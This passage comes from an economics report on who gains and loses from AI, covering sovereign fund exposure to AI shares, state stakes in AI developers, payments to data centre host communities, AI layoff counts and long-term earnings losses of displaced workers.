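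Large American technology companies caused the loss in the first quarter, according to The Next Web (2026). The fund then recovered, and in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026), chief executive Nicolai Tangen particularly credits Asian technology shares. Over the half-year, the fund's technology shares returned 25.3% and, by a rough calculation, produced more than half of its earnings on shares. Its shares in Asia and Oceania returned 31.3%, compared with 10.8% in North America. A country that had invested only in American cloud companies would have missed much of this gain.

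### The fall in autumn 2026

Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost 3.5% on its bonds and other fixed-income investments in the third quarter as interest rates rose, while its shares gained 0.5% (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026)). AI shares were therefore not the main reason for the fund's overall loss. The fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner, of which 472 billion was due to currency movements (EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026)).

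The next five weeks were worse. Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported on 6 November that the fund had lost 8% of its value, more than $160 billion, in just over four months, mainly because of American companies. If that period began at the end of June, the fund had lost about three of those eight percentage points by the end of September, mostly because the krone strengthened. The other five probably reflect the fall in AI shares more directly, though they may include some currency losses.

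A real collapse could cost far more. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* includes an "AI correction", in which AI investment fails to raise productivity and investors sell shares of all kinds. The fund's shares lose 53%, its bonds gain 10% and the whole fund loses 35%, or 7,439 billion kroner. A repeat of the 2008-09 financial crisis would cost the same portfolio about 30%. The German broadcaster DW quotes a figure of 18% for an AI correction, probably from an earlier, milder version of the test.

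The managers can do little to prepare, because the finance ministry requires them to follow a market index closely. For some time, the fund has held slightly less than the index share of some large technology companies. Deputy chief executive Trond Grande said in October that AI developers, data centre operators, energy suppliers and chip makers had all seen considerable volatility, but that he did not regard it as a systemic risk (中财网's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元，继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026)).

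### How Norwegians receive the money

Norway spends money from its fund through the national budget instead of sending residents a cheque. The government can use up to 3% of the fund's value a year, which pays for about a quarter of the budget. At the June valuation, 3% was 680 billion kroner, or roughly 120,000 kroner per resident. A Norwegian who loses a job to AI benefits through unemployment insurance, hospitals and schools, as everyone else does.

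If the fund lost 35% and stayed down, the amount allowed under the 3% limit would fall by the same proportion, and the government would eventually have to replace almost 9% of its budget. It could spread the adjustment over several years.

Norway's public fund shows that a country can gain from AI by owning shares, even with no servers at home. But it is hard to copy, because the government has paid in about 5,600 billion kroner since 1996, after withdrawals, or around a million kroner per resident. Most of the fund's present value comes from investment returns, but earning them required that capital. A government that borrowed to buy the same shares would have to pay interest whether or not AI made money.

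### Gulf and Singaporean stakes in AI developers

Several other state investors can buy private companies, and have used this freedom to invest directly in AI developers.

| Investor | Known stakes |
|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, xAI |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | xAI |
| GIC, Singapore | Anthropic |
| Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic |

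GIC and the Qatari fund took part in a September 2025 funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. GIC helped lead another round in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, about double that of five months earlier. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI early in 2026, shortly before Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took xAI over.

These stakes give a state a more direct claim than any data centre would on the asset that Wossnig expects to earn the lasting rent. If AI models become a cheap commodity, the stakes could lose most of their value, while a fund holding shares in thousands of companies would lose much less. A state that buys at a high valuation gains only if the developer does better than investors already expect.

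The investors also hold minority stakes, which give them little say in what a developer does. The Gulf states can gain some influence, as landlords or suppliers of capital, by combining these investments with the state-owned data centres described earlier.

Singapore passes investment income on to the public through its budget. The government may spend up to half of the expected long-term real return on the reserves that GIC, Temasek and the central bank manage, and this supplies around a fifth of the budget. The Gulf funds have no comparable public formula. Most residents of the Emirates are foreign workers with little claim on the state's wealth, so an Indian accountant in Dubai who loses her job to AI would probably get nothing from Abu Dhabi's shares in OpenAI.

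### The Alaska dividend

Alaska pays its residents a yearly cash dividend from a permanent fund. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the royalties from oil and other minerals into the fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property. The fund was worth $80.5 billion in June 2024, and that year's dividend was $1,702, according to polimetrics. Children receive the same amount as adults, and applicants must normally have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year.

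Under the formula in state law, roughly half of the fund's average annual realised earnings over the previous five years goes to dividends. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the state supreme court later confirmed that the legislature must approve the payment each year. Since then, lawmakers have usually set the dividend below the formula amount because they also use the fund to pay for public services. The 2025 dividend was also $1,000, worth less than a third of the 1982 payment after inflation.

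A promise to pay residents is therefore only as secure as the budget. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but not the cheque.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether the dividend makes people stop working. They compared Alaska with other states using synthetic controls, the method described earlier for American counties. The payments had no detectable effect on the overall employment rate, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, while recipients' spending created work for others. A dividend of $1,000 or $2,000 would replace only about 4% of a $40,000 salary, and is too small to show how people would respond to an income they could live on.

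### Why a data centre is not an oil field

Alaska can demand a share of the value of its oil because the state owns much of it and companies have to drill there to get it. A data centre's host has less bargaining power, because the company could build in Texas, Finland or Malaysia instead, and a host that asks for too much may get nothing. Royalties also compensate the public for the permanent loss of oil, whereas a data centre mostly uses electricity, which a power station can keep producing.

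In the Carnegie model, the Emirates' advantage over the United States was worth about $350 million on a $10 billion centre. If a host captured all of that and invested it, withdrawing 4% a year would provide $14 million annually, or $28 per person in a region of 500,000 people.

Some places can collect far more. Loudoun County's property tax on data centres raises roughly $2,700 per resident, well above Alaska's dividend. Bahar and Wright concluded that power, land and fibre matter more to hyperscale companies than tax breaks do. If they are right, a host that has these has more bargaining power than the oil comparison implies.

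### Payments to host communities

In the United States, some towns negotiate community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises money, jobs or limits on noise and water use. These agreements are still rare for data centres. The Federation of American Scientists began searching for them in early 2026 and found eight, as it describes in *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) argues for more of them, with residents helping to set the terms. The political scientist Sarah Kreps also discussed bargaining for local benefits in an October 2026 article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

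Payments to communities have so far been small compared with the investments. In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer of a $7 billion centre for OpenAI and Oracle agreed to pay about $14 million, or 0.2% of the cost, mostly for fire departments and farmland preservation. Greg LeRoy, who directs Good Jobs First, is sceptical of the whole approach and titled his 2026 piece *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order*. FAS warns that tax breaks could outweigh what a community receives in return.

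New Jersey has written an exchange of this kind into law. The state can offer AI companies up to $250 million in tax credits that they can sell, in return for investments of similar size in local start-ups, universities or business incubators. This could help the state's technology industry, but it doesn't give ordinary residents shares or cash.

In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) propose giving residents a stake through a "community equity endowment". Local investors would buy into a data centre alongside its developer, and both would transfer part of their shares to the endowment, which would pay out only if the project succeeded. Residents would decide whether to use the proceeds for a basic income, emergency grants, children's savings accounts or something else, and could also take their share as computing time.

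Polimetrics prefers a share of revenue, which is harder for a company to shrink on paper than profit. The choice between revenue and profit also matters when demand falls. The next table gives figures before corporate tax for the $10 billion campus from the earlier example, in a county of 100,000 people.

| What residents receive | Payment per person at 70% use | Payment per person at 50% use |
|---|---|---|
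| 2% of the profit | $202 | $1.60 |
| 0.5% of the revenue | $175 | $125 |

Revenue sharing is safer for residents, but the owner must pay even in a year without profit, which may stop a marginal project from going ahead. Polimetrics also warns that negotiating each deal separately lets well-organised local groups take the benefits for themselves, and that local payments could widen the gap between counties with and without data centres. A state law with one standard rate would avoid the first problem, and sharing the money across the state would reduce the second.

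None of these schemes is aimed at displaced workers, who would benefit only if they happened to live near a data centre.

### Charging for the use of AI

Governments could raise money from a charge on AI use wherever customers are, and reserve it for people who lose their jobs. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested a "token tax", named after the small units of text that a language model processes. Under his proposal, perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn each time somebody uses a model would go to the government for redistribution. The Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow and Senator Elizabeth Warren have also proposed using charges on AI to help displaced workers.

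The amount per worker would depend on how many people qualified. If customers in a country spent $100 billion a year on AI, a 3% charge would raise $3 billion. That is $30,000 each for 100,000 displaced workers, or $3,000 each for a million.

Several objections apply:

- **The charge falls on helpful uses too.** A hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay even if it dismissed nobody.
- **Companies can avoid it.** A large employer could run a free open-weight model on its own machines, leaving no sale to tax.
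- **The rate is hard to set.** If prices keep falling, a fixed charge per token becomes a heavier and heavier burden, while a percentage of revenue raises less for each task.
- **Displacement is hard to prove.** An employer may blame AI for dismissals it would have made anyway, or say nothing about AI when it is the real cause.
- **The money may arise in the wrong country.** An American tax on AI companies would do nothing for workers abroad, which is the problem that Korinek and Stiglitz raised.

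The first two objections are reasons to keep the rate low, or to combine the charge with a broader tax on profits. The fourth objection would matter less if the money went to everyone who lost a job, whatever the cause.

### A local stake or a worldwide portfolio

A government with money to invest could buy part of a data centre on its own territory, or shares in companies around the world.

| | Local data centre | Worldwide portfolio |
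|---|---|---|
| Return | Depends on one site, its tenants and its chips | Close to the market average |
| Main risk | An empty hall, obsolete chips or a chip export ban | A general fall in share prices |
| Control | Possibly a board seat and some reserved computing | A small vote in each company |
| If AI takes more jobs than expected | Profit rises only if this centre gets more business | AI sellers and employers that cut wages both gain |

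Norway's fund has earned 4.5% a year since 1998 after inflation and costs, and 6.2% a year over the past ten years. To be a better investment, a stake in a local data centre would have to earn enough above that to make up for its greater risk. It might do so if residents bought in cheaply at a site with power that nobody else could get. But in the campus example, the chip owner lost money when use fell to 50%.

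A fund that invests worldwide can still be concentrated in a few holdings and one country. Skjeseth reports that the ten largest holdings make up 20% of Norway's fund and that 55% of its investments are in the United States. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* estimates that the fund could lose 30% to 40% of its value if the world split into rival blocs.

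Control is the best argument for the local stake. Norway's fund voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026, but it owns little more than 1% of Nvidia, so it can't decide where the company sells its chips. A government that owned half of a local data centre could reserve capacity for its hospitals and universities. It could also secure that capacity by contract without buying shares, as Brazil would under its proposed 10% reservation.

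A worldwide portfolio usually protects workers better than ownership of a local data centre. A town that owns its data centre could lose jobs, property tax and dividends together if the tenant left. A broad fund should gain if AI replaces workers faster than investors expected, which is when displaced workers would most need the money. But share prices already reflect the automation investors expect, so even large job losses would bring no extra gain if investors had foreseen them. The protection could also fail in a crash. In Norway's AI correction scenario, the technology disappoints, so fewer workers might lose their jobs to automation, but many others could lose theirs in a recession just as the fund lost a third of its value.

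## Layoff records: where jobs are lost and where the computers are

Like the Dublin insurer in the earlier example, an employer in London or Manila can replace staff with a model that runs in Texas. Whether it does depends on how good the model's answers are and how much they cost compared with staff.

Suppose answering an enquiry costs a London company $5 in wages and a Manila company $1.25. An AI service does it for $1, of which 30 cents pays for computing. The London company saves $4 per enquiry and the Manila company 25 cents. If the AI developer moved its servers to a country where computing was 20% cheaper and passed on the whole difference, each company would save another 6 cents per enquiry. That might change a close decision in Manila but would hardly matter in London.

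A data centre's location matters more where the law requires bank or health records to stay in the country. A new local data centre there could let employers adopt AI sooner, which would bring forward the job losses as well as the benefits.

### The American counts

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The bank also estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres were 319,000 above trend, up from 212,000 in figures Fortune reported in June.

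Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake. The layoff count includes everyone dismissed over three and a half years, even people who have long since found other work. The construction figure is an estimate of extra jobs at a single point in time, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

The other main count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new jobs.

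| Period | Announced cuts attributed to AI (Challenger) | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | About 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | About 21,000 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The May figures are from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). The total for 2026 is from Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), and the November share is from Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). An earlier *Challenger Report* (2025) put the total from 2023 to November 2025 at 71,683. Adding the later figures gives about 193,000 by October 2026, fairly close to Goldman's 208,000.

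Both totals are small in an economy where employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people a month. Goldman's count averages about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of that. The monthly figures also vary so widely that one or two large companies can change the apparent trend. In early December Lichtenberg described the layoff count as flat, using October's figure, but Challenger's November report had just shown a sharp rise.

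### Whether the losses follow use

Goldman found a statistically significant relationship between higher AI use in an industry and both weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. The losses were in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bank had added finance, telecommunications and administrative services in an October memo. These industries buy AI, and most of their employers own no AI data centres. The relationship is only a correlation, however. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and might have shrunk afterwards even without AI.

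November's cuts fit the same pattern. Andy Challenger, the outplacement company's chief revenue officer, noted that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI as a reason for job cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest total on record (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

The figures by state are less helpful because they cover cuts for every reason, and some may reflect where a company has its headquarters. Ohio had the most cuts in November, with 15,790, followed by California, Missouri, Illinois and New York. Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centres, was not in the top five. Ohio's total probably includes many cuts at Procter & Gamble, which plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The company is based in Cincinnati, but many of those employees work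 elsewhere.

Using AI doesn't always lead to job losses. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no average effect on either through 2024 in 11 occupations exposed to AI, although many of the workers used chatbots. Their data predate the AI agents that companies now use, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

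No layoff notice lists the data centre that runs the employer's AI, so nobody can directly match lost jobs to servers. The evidence that location is irrelevant therefore comes mostly from how the technology works. Layoff records are consistent with that conclusion but aren't precise enough to prove it.

### Why employers' reasons are unreliable

Challenger records the reasons employers give for job cuts, so its figures do not independently measure what caused each cut (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, told the publication that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse.

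Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, since adopting AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. Announced cuts may also take years or never happen. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 call centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system. Its workers' union objected that calls were increasing, and the next month the bank admitted its mistake and reversed the decision.

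Both layoff counts also miss jobs lost when a company stops hiring or doesn't replace people who leave, because the company has nothing to announce. Graduates who can't find a first job therefore appear in neither count. Using its own model, Goldman estimated that AI's net effect as of June was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries, more than double its average monthly count of layoffs.

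Since March 2025, New York's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and a company that ticks it must name the technology. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. The companies that filed included Amazon, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

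A count of zero is no more believable than the largest estimates. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the form doesn't make clear what counts or whether employers must answer. Connecticut's disclosure law took effect in October 2026, and California's will follow in July 2027. California will also publish quarterly totals, which should be more useful if the state defines the cause clearly.

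Companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions, according to Goldman research (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, they will probably blame the economy for cuts that AI made possible. Goldman thinks the wave of AI layoffs that many people expected in 2026 has been delayed, and expects employers to do little hiring or firing for another year (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Low counts of AI layoffs today are therefore weak evidence about how many jobs AI will eventually replace.

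### Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

A company that builds data centres may cut jobs because AI now does the work, because it wants to spend the payroll money on computing, or for ordinary reasons such as having too many managers. Jobs that AI has taken over are unlikely to return, but a company that cut jobs to pay for chips may hire again when its spending falls.

Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, a tenth of its staff, and cancelled 6,000 vacancies. In a memo quoted by OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), the company said it was doing this for efficiency and "to offset the other investments we're making". Meta planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, nearly double the 2025 amount, according to Fortune (2026).

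If each employee cost $400,000 a year, including shares, the layoffs would save roughly $3.2 billion a year, only about 5% of the roughly $60 billion increase in capital spending. But when the company calculates its profit, it spreads the cost of new equipment over several years. Over six years, the extra $60 billion would add $10 billion to annual costs, and the layoffs would offset almost a third of that. Shifting money from payroll to computing is therefore a plausible motive for the layoffs, even though the savings can't finance the construction.

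*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta also planned, in a scheme called Project OT, for AI agents to take over much of the daily work and small teams to supervise them. Executives considered shrinking many teams by up to 60%, in two waves. Hours before the first wave, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the second.

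*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Meta's internal data, its AI agents were producing far more code but few more product features. Employees were also in revolt, and Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind about the plan. Meta described the project as an effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority work. It moved 7,000 people into AI roles the same week. The May layoffs therefore look more like a shift in spending and a bet on future automation than a response to work AI had already taken over. Agents have improved since then, so a similar plan might succeed later.

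Amazon has given several explanations for its job cuts. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. When the company cut 14,000 corporate jobs that October, it said in a memo that AI was transformative and that the organisation needed to be leaner. Two days later Jassy told investors that neither money nor AI was really behind the cuts, at least for now, and blamed a culture with too many layers. Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026 and planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Someone counting AI layoffs could reasonably include October's cuts because of the memo, or treat them as ordinary restructuring because of Jassy's later remarks.

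Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025, but it had roughly 228,000 employees that June, the same as a year earlier, so it was evidently also hiring. In 2026 it offered voluntary retirement to about 8,750 people, around 7% of its American staff, according to The American Bazaar. People who accept choose to leave, so they are not displaced in the strict sense, but their jobs may still disappear.

That same April, Microsoft announced new AI investments in Japan and Australia (Fortune 2026). Data centre technicians in Sydney don't do the work of programmers in Seattle, so the timing alone doesn't show that American jobs are moving abroad. If spending on data centres puts pressure on Microsoft to cut its payroll, a centre in Texas does so as much as one in Australia. An American tax on foreign centres could add to that pressure by making the same computing more expensive.

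### Outsourcing in India and the Philippines

India and the Philippines sell the kinds of work that AI does best, including software testing, customer support and data entry. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, estimated that the industry employed about 5.8 million people in early 2025, about 126,000 more than a year before. The Philippine outsourcing industry had about 1.82 million workers at the end of 2024 and expected to add tens of thousands in 2025. Industry associations have an interest in optimistic figures, but there was no sign of a collapse in either total at that point.

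But large employers were already cutting jobs. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's biggest technology services company, announced in July 2025 that it would dismiss about 12,000 people, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a skills mismatch and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. TCS's workforce shrank by nearly 20,000 in the following quarter, a figure that includes resignations. Industry employment could still grow because multinationals were expanding their own offices in India, often hiring the same kinds of engineers.

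TCS's data centre business, HyperVault, planned about a gigawatt of capacity. If HyperVault hired at the staffing ratio listed for Google's Visakhapatnam hub, it would provide about 1,700 permanent jobs, or one for every seven that TCS said it would cut. Indian shareholders may profit from HyperVault, but most of the dismissed employees can't expect to work there.

Three studies give better evidence on cause and effect than company announcements do:

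- **Job listings in South Asia.** World Bank economists reported in October 2025 that listings for the white-collar jobs most easily replaced by AI had fallen by about 20%, compared with other jobs, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.
- **Freelance work.** Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025) studied a large online platform where clients hire freelancers. Demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend. Demand for other skills grew.
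- **Customer support.** Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour.

The call centre study has the most convincing design, because some agents got the assistant months before others doing the same work. But it measured productivity rather than job losses. With a 15% gain, a company could handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer agents, or lower its prices and win more business. The study also tested an assistant from 2020 and 2021 that suggested replies to agents, whereas newer systems can answer customers by themselves.

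The South Asian result is closer to a measure of displacement, but employers can list fewer jobs without dismissing anyone. Technology companies around the world also reduced hiring in late 2022 as interest rates rose, and comparing occupations may not remove all of that effect. The freelance study has the clearest link to particular tasks, though few outsourcing employees work on such platforms. Together, these findings make it likely that AI has reduced demand for some routine office work in these countries, but they don't show how many employees have lost jobs.

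The true number of jobs lost to AI could be hard to find even in good national records. If an American retailer replaces a Manila call centre with an AI service, the Philippine company loses a contract and dismisses the agents. Its layoff notice may cite the lost client rather than AI, and Challenger will not count the jobs because it tracks employers in the United States.

India is building data centres rapidly and the Philippines has far less capacity than neighbouring Malaysia, but both countries are exposed to job losses from AI because of the work their people do.

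### The people who lose jobs and the people who get them

US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2024 show how much pay differs between the two groups. The last row uses the Virginia average from the state audit agency.

| Job | Typical annual pay in the United States | Effect of AI and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representative | $42,830 | Reduced demand |
| Graphic designer | $61,300 | Reduced demand |
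| Software developer | $133,080 | Weaker hiring, especially of beginners |
| Electrician | $62,350 | Extra work while construction lasts |
| Data centre employee | About $100,000 | A small number of permanent jobs |

In the United States, becoming an electrician would raise a customer service worker's pay by almost half but cut a software developer's by more than half. A call centre agent in Manila, who may earn about $5,000 or $6,000 a year, would need a visa to take any of these jobs there.

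An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes about two years from approval to first operation. Someone who started an apprenticeship when a centre was approved would therefore usually qualify about two or three years after it opened. Apprentices earn wages while they learn, but they will find similar work afterwards only if the building boom continues.

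Women hold about two-thirds of customer service jobs in the United States but only around 3% of electricians' jobs. Location is another obstacle. California accounted for 20% of all job cuts announced in 2026, while one of the new AI campuses, built by Hut 8, is in St. Francisville, a small Louisiana town. A designer with children at school in San Jose is unlikely to move there for a job that may last two years.

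The construction boom helps some workers. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, but specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. Data centres probably account for part of both gains. If companies built more of their centres in Finland or Malaysia, American builders and manufacturers would lose some of that work.

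There is little evidence of people moving from the shrinking jobs to the growing ones. Google has funded a programme to train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices, but it is aimed at the whole trade, not at dismissed office staff. The 7,000 people Meta moved went to AI roles inside the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports, in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, that Goldman found displaced workers took about five weeks longer to find a job and tended to end up in another one exposed to AI, with those aged 35 and over hit hardest. A dismissed support agent is therefore more likely to move to another office than to a building site, and may face the same risk there.

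## Follow-up studies of displaced workers: how much they lose

A support agent who loses her job to AI and finds another office job may still earn less for years. Economists have measured such earnings losses after earlier mass layoffs by following workers through tax or social insurance records, in some cases for 20 years. Those layoffs predate today's AI systems, so not every result will apply to people losing their jobs now.

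### How economists measure the loss

Researchers usually start with people who had worked for the same employer for at least three years. They compare those who left while the employer was cutting 30% or more of its workforce with similar workers who kept their jobs. Large cuts make the comparison fairer because an employer that dismisses only a few people may choose the least productive, who might have earned less in later years anyway.

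Suppose two clerks each earn $40,000. One loses her job and five years later earns $34,000, while the other stays and by then earns $44,000. The first clerk would probably have had the same raises if she had stayed, so her loss is $10,000 a year, or 25% of her former pay, not just the $6,000 drop in her pay.

### Pennsylvania in the 1980s

Most later research builds on *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993). They used quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of Pennsylvania's employees, and studied people who had been with one employer since at least 1974. Six years after a mass layoff, these workers were still losing about 25% of their former pay, with little sign of recovery after the third year.

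Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced workers' earnings started to fall behind about three years before they lost their jobs, as struggling employers made more temporary layoffs. If they had compared later pay only with the final year in the old job, their estimate of the loss would have been almost 50% smaller.

| Former industry | Average annual loss five years after leaving |
|---|---|
| Primary metals | $11,200 |
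| Transport, communications and utilities | $9,060 |
| Motor vehicles | About $6,500 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | About $6,500 |
| Machinery | $4,420 |
| Finance and services | $2,530 |

Finance and services are the closest match to the office work that AI threatens. The median displaced worker in the whole study had earned about $23,000 a year, so losing $2,530 a year is roughly 11% of typical pay. That is much less than a steelworker lost, but still a lot.

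Displaced manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job lost about 20% of their expected earnings, while those who left manufacturing lost 38%. Local conditions also mattered, but even if all of Pennsylvania had done as well as the Philadelphia area, the average long-term loss would have been only 30% smaller.

### Twenty years of lost earnings

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records to add up 20 years of losses for men aged 50 or under who lost their jobs between 1980 and 2005. They discounted future losses at 5% a year, so $1,000 lost ten years from now counts as about $614 today.

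| National unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss in years of former earnings | Loss as a share of expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.1 | 10% |
| 5% to 5.9% | 1.6 | 11% |
| 6% to 6.9% | 1.6 | 11% |
| 7% to 7.9% | 2.1 | 14% |
| 8% or more | 2.8 | 20% |

Displaced workers lose an average of 1.4 years of their former earnings when unemployment is below 6%, and 2.8 years when it is above 8%. For somebody who earned $40,000 a year, that is $56,000 or $112,000. If companies wait for a recession to make automation layoffs, as Goldman's research suggests they have done before, workers will face the larger loss.

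These losses are large compared with what a host community collects from a data centre. The $10 billion campus in the earlier example paid $50 million a year in local taxes. Each year, that would fully compensate about 900 displaced workers who had earned $40,000 a year if the job market was good, but only about 450 if it was bad.

Women lost 1.5 years of former earnings, slightly less than the 1.7 years men lost. Men in their twenties lost 2.1 years' worth, more than men in their thirties (1.2) or forties (1.8), partly because their former pay was low and would have risen. As a share of expected earnings, men in their fifties lost the most, at 24% over the ten years that Davis and von Wachter counted for them.

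All these figures depend on the comparison group. Davis and von Wachter compare displaced workers with people who stayed in their jobs for at least the next couple of years, leaving out those who quit or lost a job in a smaller layoff. Adding those people to the comparison group reduces the estimated loss by about a quarter. But the result was close to the original when the researchers compared everyone at the shrinking companies, including those who kept their jobs, with workers elsewhere. Employers' choice of whom to dismiss therefore doesn't explain most of the loss.

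### Deaths after a layoff

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania records to national death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after displacement and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If this increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

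The risk of death in middle age is low. If 3 in every 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, the first-year increase would raise that number to between 4.5 and 6.

Lower and less stable earnings probably account for much of the long-term increase in death rates. Displacement reduced these men's long-run earnings by 15% to 20%. From the relationship between earnings and death rates in the same records, Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that a fall of this size could explain 50% to 75% of the increase, and more variable earnings another 20% to 25%. Some of the men may also have lost health insurance, which the records don't cover.

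In Europe, where health insurance doesn't usually depend on having a job, researchers found higher death rates after job loss in Sweden and Norway but not in Finland. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* estimates that a sudden firm closure raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points, apparently through stress and lifestyle changes. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, job loss close to retirement had little effect on deaths.

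Sullivan and von Wachter warn that their figures may be too high for a typical layoff because Pennsylvania's recession was severe. An office worker who loses a job in a strong economy and soon finds another at similar pay probably faces a much smaller risk.

### Why pay stays low

Most displaced workers find another job, so time out of work explains only part of the long-term loss. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) studied layoffs from 2008 to 2010 in Washington State, where employers report hours as well as pay. They found that nearly all the loss in the first year came from working fewer hours. After five years, the workers still earned 16% less than the comparison group, and about 70% of that gap came from lower hourly pay.

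They then divided the fall in hourly pay into three parts:

- About 57% came from losing a good match. A bookkeeper who speaks Korean, for example, may be worth more to a company that trades with Korea than to most other employers.
- About 17% came from moving to employers that pay everyone less.
- The other 26% includes lost seniority, lost experience of one company's ways of working, and any stigma from having been laid off.

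In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) use German records and attribute most of the fall in wages to a different cause, which is that people moved to lower-paying employers. Men in West Germany who lost their jobs during recessions earned about 15% less for at least 15 years, roughly twice the loss in good times.

The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Schmieder and colleagues partly reconcile them by grouping workers according to how well their old employer paid, since people who leave a high-paying company have more pay to lose. The Washington estimates also cover only people who claimed unemployment insurance at some point, about a third of the displaced workers in the records.

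If the German explanation is right, a new employer that pays well could make up for much of the loss. A lost match between worker and employer is harder to replace, because the worker needs an employer with a particular use for her skills.

### Differences between European countries

Results from different countries are hard to compare because researchers have used different definitions of a layoff and different comparison groups. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applies one method to records from seven countries. The table shows workers' position five years after displacement.

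| Country | Fall in annual earnings | Fall in the chance of having a job (percentage points) | Share of wage loss from moving to lower-paying employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 11% | 4 | 51% |
| Denmark | 12% | 4 | 44% |
| France | 12% | 6 | 68% |
| Austria | 22% | 9 | 57% |
| Portugal | 24% | 17 | About 100% |
| Italy | 28% | 18 | 49% |
| Spain | 33% | 16 | 35% |

Losses are largest in southern Europe, mainly because more displaced workers there never return to work. Permanent withdrawal accounts for 75% to 80% of the employment effect in Italy, Spain and Portugal, and women are more likely than men to withdraw.

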